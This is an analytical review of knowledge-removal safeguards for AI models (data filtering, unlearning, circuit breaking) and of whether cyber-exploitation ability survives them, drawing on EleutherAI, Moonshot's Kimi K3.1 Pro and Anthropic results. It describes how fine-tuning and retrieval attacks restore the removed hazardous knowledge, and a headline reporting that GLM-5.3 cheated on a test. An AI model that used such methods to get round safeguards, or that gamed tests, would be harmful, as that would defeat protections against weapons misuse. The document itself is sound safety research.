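Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt. The combination also withstood prompts containing 16 example questions and answers, against which filtering alone had done worse than circuit breaking. Filtering also complements circuit breaking by resisting the fine-tuning that quickly defeats it. However, EleutherAI reports that no defence it tested withstood retraining combined with retrieval.

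EleutherAI argued in 2025 that a model gives an attacker little extra help when it relies on a search tool, since the attacker could search without it. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats what it finds, but weaker for a model that can work through a long task by itself, because a person needs time and training to read, compare and apply hundreds of papers.

The same property can be useful to a developer that hosts its own model. EleutherAI suggests keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' requests can reach. A vetted vaccine researcher would use the same model weights as the public, but with access to the database.

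### The cost of putting the knowledge back

There is little public evidence about larger models. The largest language models in these fine-tuning experiments are EleutherAI's, with 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI described extensive fine-tuning attacks on its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, but EleutherAI notes that OpenAI didn't report how many examples or steps the attacks involved. Outsiders therefore can't compare the result with the experiments on smaller models.

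Developers of specialised biological models have also relied on filtering. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that the durability of this safeguard is untested in biological models, and sets out to measure how much it takes to undo the filtering in protein models of several sizes.

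For language models, the need for computing power is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. EleutherAI concedes that 300 million tokens isn't much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. It expects good training text to be the bottleneck, perhaps costing tens of thousands of dollars and requiring considerable expert help. It bases this estimate on WMDP, which cost more than $200,000 to build.

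That comparison is rough because the WMDP budget also covered writing and checking thousands of questions. The papers in its biology forget set came from PubMed, so an attacker might assemble a similar collection for less. Truly dangerous knowledge could cost much more to collect, because less of it is public and fewer people can recognise it. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a collection relates to what a model can learn from it.

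The main practical difference from unlearning is that an attacker has to collect papers containing the missing knowledge and pay to train the filtered model on them. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, ten harmless examples restored most of an RMU model's accuracy, so an attacker could recover the unlearned knowledge without having any of it himself. Filtering therefore makes a dangerous capability harder and more expensive to restore, but not impossible. The added difficulty matters most to an attacker who lacks the expertise to choose the right papers. A well-funded laboratory or a state that already has such experts would find it much easier to overcome.

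## How much useful knowledge is lost with the dangerous knowledge

Most studies of unlearning, filtering and localisation report that the model kept its general abilities, which usually means that its average score on broad tests hardly changed. Researchers who look at individual subjects tend to find losses in subjects close to the removed one, such as medicine and chemistry after the removal of biology.

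### What an average can hide

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's average MMLU score by only one point, although Li and colleagues found sharp drops in virology and computer security. The average weights 57 subjects equally, so a 28-point drop in each of those two would lower it by about one point if the other scores stayed the same.

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI used MMLU and three tests that need little or no science. In PIQA, the model answers questions about everyday physical situations. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

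| Model | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9 | 76.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 56.0 |
| Weak filter | 44.8 | 76.9 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 43.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 55.5 |

The weak-filter model has a higher average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the difference comes from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which tells us nothing about biology. The strong filter cost 1.7 points on MMLU. Since guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model was only 19.9 points above chance, and the loss was

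1.7 / 19.9 ≈ 9%

of that margin. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. The weak filter may have done better on MMLU because EleutherAI replaced the documents it removed with others that the term list had flagged and the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

EleutherAI also scored MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately, as a test of harmless biology, and judged the filters' effects on general capabilities to be minor. It left virology and medical genetics out of this score because they overlap heavily with WMDP. That is reasonable, since the filters may be meant to lower virology scores. But EleutherAI's separate score for non-biology subjects also excludes both subjects, so neither score shows how the filters affected the two subjects they were most likely to harm.

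The removed documents give a better idea of what a specialist might lose. EleutherAI published a random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed from the last phase of training, two from each of six sources. The sample included a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. Most of the documents the filters removed in that phase were scientific papers, often on biomedicine, public health and virology.

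A model doesn't need the basketball article, but losing many papers like the one on hepatitis could make it less useful to a doctor or medical researcher, and none of EleutherAI's tests would detect the loss. EleutherAI acknowledges that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss, though it expects better classifiers to reduce the problem.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

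A Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues suggests that better classifiers may not be enough to preserve useful knowledge. Their weak filter kept the articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, and the filtered model trained on slightly more of this text than the unfiltered model did. It still had a 7% compute penalty on these subjects.

The most likely explanation is that the model had been learning some medicine and chemistry from the biology articles. Even with a filter that labelled every article correctly, the model would therefore have lost some useful knowledge.

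SGTM had a larger penalty, at 38% on the neighbouring subjects and 5% on general knowledge, which here means culture, geography, history and society. The tests covered no mathematics, physics or computing, so the effect on the rest of science is unknown.

Rathi and Radford found smaller losses on exam questions. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, token filtering slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU's biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. Answers to everyday instructions did not get much worse. The token-filtered models knew less medicine than the document-filtered one but did about as well on all the retained subjects.

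Exam scores are a coarse measure for models this small, so Rathi and Radford also compared the two kinds of filter using loss on research papers. They trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of varying strictness, then measured each model's loss on medical papers, where it should be high, and on biology papers, where it should be low. For any given loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers. Filtering tokens therefore lets a developer remove the same amount of medical knowledge while losing less knowledge of biology, though some is still lost.

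The apparent loss of useful knowledge also depends on what a study aims to remove. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge from their models, so they counted low scores in anatomy, medical genetics and virology as successes. A developer who wanted to remove only weapons knowledge would count the same scores as serious damage.

### Pairs of harmless and hazardous questions

A more direct way to test for damage near the hazard is to pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. Ronchetti did this in October 2026 with 519 pairs from a benchmark called ConceptGuard, which he had kept out of training. He measured

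separation = share of harmless questions answered − share of hazardous questions answered.

Separation is 1 for a model that answers every harmless question and refuses every hazardous one, and 0 for a model that treats both kinds alike. Projected LoRA, the version of the method that trains a small adapter, raised Qwen3.5-4B's separation from 0.77 to 0.96.

This is a good result for a chatbot that should refuse the right requests, but it is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge. Ronchetti's "accuracy" on harmless questions is the share the model answers rather than refuses, whether or not the answers are correct. All four of his models answered at least 99.6% of these questions before unlearning. A model could forget most of what it knew about computer security and still keep that score by giving wrong answers instead of refusing.

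Something like this may have happened to Granite-4.2-3B. The table shows the effect of Closed-Form Weight Surgery, the version of the method that needs no training. The first column gives the share of harmless-query activity that the edit had to leave unchanged. The other columns are percentages.

| Harmless activity protected | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
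| Original model | 38.4 | 52.4 | 99.6 |
| 99% | 36.0 | 47.9 | 99.6 |
| 95% | 31.5 | 41.1 | 99.6 |
| 90% | 28.7 | 35.0 | 99.4 |

At the 95% setting, the model lost about 52% of its above-chance score on hazardous questions and 41% of its above-chance score on MMLU. At the 90% setting, the losses were 72% and 64%. Projected LoRA was even less selective on this model, with losses of 77% and 73% at the 95% setting. The model still answered 99.8% of the harmless questions, however.

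Granite's losses may have occurred because the edit protected only directions drawn from harmless questions close to the hazard. That may have left much of the model's other knowledge unprotected.

In the other three models at the 95% setting, MMLU fell by at most 2.6 points, but the hazardous score fell by at most 2.1. MMLU fell substantially wherever the hazardous score did. Ronchetti concludes that his method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the hazardous facts. The results for SmolLM3-3B support this reading. It answered nearly all the hazardous questions before unlearning, so the method had almost no existing refusal behaviour to build on, and the model's separation stayed close to zero.

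### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Hazardous and harmless work often use the same words and methods. In Ronchetti's example, checking a security patch takes much of the knowledge that an attacker would use to exploit the flaw. In such cases the work differs mostly in the person's intent, which a passage of text may not reveal.

Ronchetti also suggests how this overlap affects the model itself. The early layers mostly process words and grammar, which are nearly the same for a harmless question and its hazardous partner. Only the later layers combine the words into a representation of the sentence's purpose. A model also represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so many concepts share the same weights, and an edit aimed at one can damage another. He did not measure how close the paired questions' representations are inside the models, so this explanation is plausible but not an experimental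 result.

Filtering has a related problem with documents that mix subjects. One web page that Rathi and Radford used to train their classifiers is about growing vegetables without soil but briefly discusses *E. coli* and salmonella in food. EleutherAI found that articles about the economic and social effects of COVID-19 were a common source of false alarms. A token filter can remove the sentence about bacteria and keep the rest of the page, but it doesn't help when the same sentence would be useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

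The developer must decide how much legitimate use to give up, and that decision depends on values as well as technique. EleutherAI notes that acceptable-use rules tend to leave grey areas for dual-use knowledge. It set this problem aside by using WMDP to define what to remove.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Removing knowledge might also make a model worse at recognising dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were worse at identifying toxic text and harder to train to respond well to it. A filtered model might similarly not recognise that it should refuse a question about a pathogen, and give a confident but false answer.

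They tested this with their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models. They fine-tuned each model to respond to common health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to ordinary instructions normally, then tested it on new examples of both. They repeated the training three times and used Claude to identify the refusals.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model was poor at telling the two apart and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The results were similar when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence.

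The unfiltered model must have refused no more than about half of the health questions, because a rate can't double to more than 100%. So the refusal training worked poorly on a model with medical knowledge. More thorough refusal training might make the difference smaller.

Rathi and Radford explain the result by the model's unfamiliarity with medical words. A model trained with token removal has seen almost none, so it can learn to refuse any question containing unfamiliar material. Toxic sentences, by contrast, consist mostly of ordinary words, so the model has to identify toxicity from how those words are used. Familiarity might also explain the document-filtered model's trouble, since that model had seen medical words scattered through documents that the filter kept.

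Their other tests support this. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. It did only marginally worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. But classifiers on the filtered models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed. The filtered models seem to represent everything in the removed domain as similarly unfamiliar.

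Rathi and Radford consider this good enough for refusals, since the model only has to decline questions it can't answer. It would be a problem for a developer who wanted the model to treat parts of the removed subject differently, such as by refusing questions about making a virus more contagious but referring a parent worried about an infection to a doctor.

Weapons knowledge is also less distinctive than medicine. If a filter removed only the dangerous part of virology, the model would still learn most of the field's vocabulary. Dangerous questions would then be fairly similar to its training data, and it might not learn to refuse them as easily. The experiment shows that a model can still learn to refuse questions about a whole, distinctive subject that was filtered out, but it doesn't test the narrower filtering that developers want.

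### What specialists might lose

High-school and college exams can't show whether a model is still useful to a working scientist. A virologist, for example, needs help with recent papers, unusual methods and little-known details. A filter for hazardous biology is especially likely to remove this knowledge because it most closely resembles the hazardous material.

The models in these experiments were also too weak to reveal such losses, because a model with little expert knowledge can't lose much of it. EleutherAI's unfiltered model answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly, and Rathi and Radford found that even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant exams unless they were trained on educational web pages. A frontier model might lose far more to the same filter, because it would have learned much more from the papers that the filter removes.

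Critics of filtering argue that removing only text directly about weapons has little effect on what a capable model can do, and that a filter broad enough to work would remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful for science. Nobody has published a frontier-scale experiment that measures both the reduction in dangerous capability and the loss of scientific usefulness, so the size of that loss remains uncertain.

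One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, speaking in a personal capacity, has replied that most people don't need expert knowledge of dual-use subjects. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The public version would be for more than 99% of users and might be useful up to roughly the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other version further on the removed text, and biologists and other specialists could register to use it.

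This would considerably reduce the loss to science if the people who need the knowledge are few and easy to identify. A professor at a large university could probably register easily. A doctor in a small clinic or a student new to the field might find it harder, though either could have a good reason to ask. The estimate that the public version would be useful up to the first year of a doctorate is a guess, since the published tests stop at roughly college level.

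The specialist version might be weaker than a model trained on the removed text from the start. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that training on a subject after pretraining may be less effective than including it during pretraining. Localisation might avoid this, since the full model learns the material throughout pretraining, but in the Wikipedia experiment the settings that removed biology best also left the full model poor at biology.

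## Whether dangerous skills grow out of general ability

Losing some useful knowledge may be acceptable if removal reliably withholds the dangerous ability. But removal may fail to withhold it when a model can build the ability from skills that no developer wants to remove. The usual example is finding and exploiting software flaws. To find a flaw, a hacker reads code closely and notices where a program does something its author didn't intend, as a programmer does when debugging. To exploit it, the hacker plans a series of steps, writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, which is how most programming works.

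In a modest version of this argument, removing material about hacking weakens a model's hacking skill but leaves much of it. In a bolder version, the removal makes little lasting difference, because a model that programs well enough can work out what is missing. If the bolder version is right, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should shrink as general ability grows. Several developers of leading models have tried to limit their models' cyber ability. Their results support the modest version well but don't yet test the bolder one.

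### Why software differs from biology

When working on software, a model can check its ideas by running a program, which often takes only seconds. A model that was never taught a technique may therefore rediscover it by trial and error. Developers use the same quick feedback in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever behavior led to success.

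Weapons biology depends more on specialised facts, such as how a particular organism behaves under particular conditions. People learned these facts in laboratories, and a model can't work out most of them by reasoning or test a guess by running it. This is probably one reason filtering biological text lowered scores on recall tests so much.

Cybersecurity also depends on facts, but many of them appear in harmless text. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on open-source programs with deliberately inserted flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can presumably spot the altered part more easily. A filter for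 hacking material would leave such code in the training data because it is ordinary public software. Two researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme suspect that a model's cyber knowledge is connected to its knowledge of other subjects, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

Biology differs only in degree, since planning an experiment and working out why it failed are skills too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on automated tests of chemical and biological ability. It did about as well as Mythos 5, although other evidence led Anthropic to judge Mythos 5 the stronger model in this area. General progress therefore seems to raise ability in biology as well, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from knowing more facts.

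### A model without deliberate cyber training

Anthropic experimented with reducing cyber ability more than other abilities in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5, released in July, on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cybersecurity skill it has probably comes from general improvement.

Anthropic withheld practice at hacking, which is different from filtering text about hacking out of the training data. The training data for Opus 5 included public text from the internet, where there is plenty of material on security, so the model may have been trained on a good deal of text about hacking.

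Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on four tests, with its safeguards switched off:

- OSS-Fuzz gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without clues and get as far as it can towards controlling the program.
- Firefox 147 supplies known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and asks for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to do something the program should prevent. Some of the browser's usual defences are absent.
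- ExploitBench does the same for 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Chrome, with more of the defences in place. Each model made 410 attempts.
- CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many stages on computer networks. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
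| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 produced 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 22 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, a model's ability to write exploits can increase several times over without anyone deliberately training it to do so.

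The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. On average, though, it completed fewer steps there than Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Opus 5 didn't finish the attack on the third range, an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had done so, in 3 of 10 attempts.

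The institute judged Opus 5 and the two Mythos models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside them. Its test networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker can use many of these without developing a new exploit, which may be why Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models here but worse on Firefox.

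### Why exploitation lagged behind finding flaws

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Opus 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at this. The OSS-Fuzz numbers, 4 and 13, are too small to give more than a rough measure of the difference, but the Firefox results are clearer. On Firefox, Opus 4.8 finished about 13% of its attempts that made any progress, Opus 5 about 60% and Mythos 5 about 98%.

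A general improvement in reliability can produce large jumps in results like these. Suppose that an exploit takes ten steps and that a failure at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of its attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

The calculation shows how Opus 5 could have improved so much without special practice, although real exploits don't consist of ten equally difficult steps and a model can often correct its mistakes. To finish 98% of its attempts, Opus 5 would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, so the remaining gap to Mythos 5 is also large.

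Targeted training might explain that gap. GLM-5.3 offers some support, because it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and Z.ai added data and practice tasks for discovering vulnerabilities to its post-training. Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* gives Z.ai's own figures for both models. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw, the score rose only from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitBench, it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a larger test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the number of exploits completed within two hours rose from 29 to 105.

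The largest gains were in exploitation, the area where Opus 5 lagged. But Z.ai also made the general training tasks more varied and used more computing power. It says cyber ability grew faster than it expected as this training expanded. Its figures can't show how much of the gain came from the vulnerability data.

Anthropic's comparison has a similar confound, because its models differ in more than cyber training. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. A model that is more reliable at everything would also finish more exploits. But Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and slightly ahead on some other tests, so a general difference doesn't obviously explain such a large gap on Firefox. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model that differ only in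 their cyber training.

### Removing cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published something close to that comparison. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push cyber capability beyond that of any existing model.

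According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training expanded. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It then removed the security material from both stages.

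Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these removals, using an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Most of the scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The GLM-5.3 score comes from the benchmark table in an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

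| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but left most of the skill in place. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3 and the released one gained 47.7, so the share of the gain that survived was

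47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%.

The removal might barely slow a persistent attacker. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to solve as many tasks as the unfiltered version solves in three. In practice, the released model may never solve some tasks, however many attempts it gets, and for those the removal would give real protection.

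Even the doubling is uncertain, because the test seems to be very small. All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, as the last column shows. If the test does have 21 tasks, the version with the data removed failed four and the other version failed two. Chance alone would split six failures at least this unevenly about two times in three. The scores are good evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at exploitation than Kimi K3, but weak evidence that removing the data had any effect.

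The test may also understate the effect. The unfiltered version solved nearly every task, so an easier or harder set could have produced a different gap. ExploitGym would be a better test for this comparison, since the released model solved only 20.7% of its tasks, which leaves plenty of room for another version to do better.

### Where the remaining skill came from

Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot attributed the rise in cyber ability to better general coding data, while Maier's summary emphasises security content and security tasks. Both explanations could be right. By Moonshot's figures, the removed material accounts for about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. The rest would then come from general training or from security material that the filter missed.

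Moonshot's other results make it less convincing that exploitation improved simply because coding did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the new model scored 61.2% on an in-house test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. Coding therefore rose by about 5 points while exploitation rose by 48. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, and a small gain in reliability can greatly increase success on tasks with many steps. But exploitation may also have improved for reasons that this coding test doesn't capture.

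Moonshot's removal also came late. The company describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with more post-training, and the removals Maier describes affected mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtering was much less effective when it started partway through pretraining. Moonshot's comparison therefore tests late filtering, and a model that had never seen the material might have ended up much further behind.

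General ability doesn't automatically bring skill at exploitation, as Kimi K3 shows. It did well on general tests, but NIST, the American standards institute, found that it was much weaker than leading American models at attacking a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

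Kimi K3 may have been weak at exploitation because its training data contained little of it. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive cyber work. Answers collected from Claude would therefore include a lot of programming but little exploitation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on such answers, it accidentally tested data filtering, and the dangerous skill did lag well behind general ability for a time. However, the distillation is only alleged, and Kimi K3 may have been weak at exploitation for other reasons.

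If the explanation is right, Kimi K3.1 Pro weakens the case for this kind of separation, because more training removed most of the deficit even though Moonshot had taken out security material. The deficit may have lasted only until the model became good enough at long tasks.

### Tests since the release of the weights

Moonshot published the weights on 5 November. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest cyber score of any open-weight model. The model refused none of the questions on safety grounds, so anyone who downloads it can fully use whatever skill remained after the data removal. The ranking can't show how much the removal reduced that skill, because it doesn't include the unfiltered version.

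IT之家 reports that the model also came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 long sessions with real users. This suggests that any damage to its general usefulness was limited. Measuring the damage would require coding scores for the unfiltered version as well, since the extra post-training could have hidden a loss.

Comparing models on public tests is another way to examine how coding relates to exploitation. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can complete realistic programming tasks. The next table gives percentage scores from IT之家.

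| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost level with Opus 5.5 at programming but well behind it at exploitation. It beats GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at programming but trails both at exploitation. Partial removal would produce this pattern, and the gap is wider than the two tasks in Moonshot's own test suggest. The companies also trained these models differently in many other ways, and Maier notes that Moonshot took its competitors' scores from public rankings, company documents and its own runs.

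However, Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite having had cyber material removed, outscored GLM-5.3 on all three exploitation tests in the two tables, even though Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to discover vulnerabilities. General ability, or something that comes with it, evidently made up for Kimi's lack of practice. The released Kimi model also comes close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, where Anthropic reports 78% for Mythos 5 and 70% for Opus 5, though the companies may have used different settings.

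Colville concludes that filtering slows gains in cyber ability but doesn't stop them while general coding ability keeps improving. The jump from Kimi K3 is strong evidence that filtering doesn't stop the gains. The claim that it slows them is plausible, but Moonshot's two versions have scores from only one point in training. Measuring a delay would require continuing to train the filtered version until it reached 90.5%.

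### Tencent and other developers

Tencent, another Chinese company, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as the journalists Ding and Anderson reported. Hy4 then came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The reduction evidently didn't stop the model from being useful in finance. But financial work has little in common with exploitation, so it is an easy test of what the model retained. Tests of debugging and code review would be more informative, as would exploitation scores from before and after the reduction.

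Recent Alibaba models also have reduced offensive abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest large model. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Companies facing such a rule have a reason to show that they reduced the risk, which makes independent measurements more important. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, though no method completely eliminates the risk.

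### An experiment that could settle the question

A developer could train three otherwise identical models from scratch on different data. One would train on everything, and another would train without cyber material at any stage, including reinforcement learning. A control model would instead lose the same amount of other specialised programming text, because a model might get worse at exploitation simply from training on less code. The developer would then give all three increasing amounts of general coding practice and test them at several points.

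If S_full(a) and S_filtered(a) are the exploitation scores of the first two models when both have general coding ability a, the quantity of interest is

G(a) = S_full(a) − S_filtered(a).

If the gap G between the filtered and unfiltered models shrinks towards zero as general ability a rises, the dangerous skill grows out of general ability, and withholding data only delays it. If G stays large or widens, the data supplies something that general ability doesn't replace. Scores near 0% or 100% would distort the result, because two models that fail everything or solve everything show no gap even if their skill differs. The developer could avoid this by also measuring how much extra general training the filtered model needs to catch up.

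The test would need hundreds of tasks. With 21 tasks and scores like Moonshot's, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 21 points. With ExploitGym's 869 tasks and scores around 30%, it is about 4 points, so a 10-point difference would stand out. The tasks should use private programs written for the test, because familiarity with public software can be mistaken for skill, as GLM-5.3's reliance on remembered code shows. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show how much of any gap is due to chance.

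For an open-weight model, the developer should also briefly fine-tune the filtered version on the missing material, because even a large gap would offer little protection if a few hundred steps of training closed it.

The experiment would be expensive, and small models can't replace large ones as they did in the research on medicine and Wikipedia. Claude Sonnet 5, a recent commercial model, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. A model that weak would probably produce none whether or not it was trained on the cyber data.
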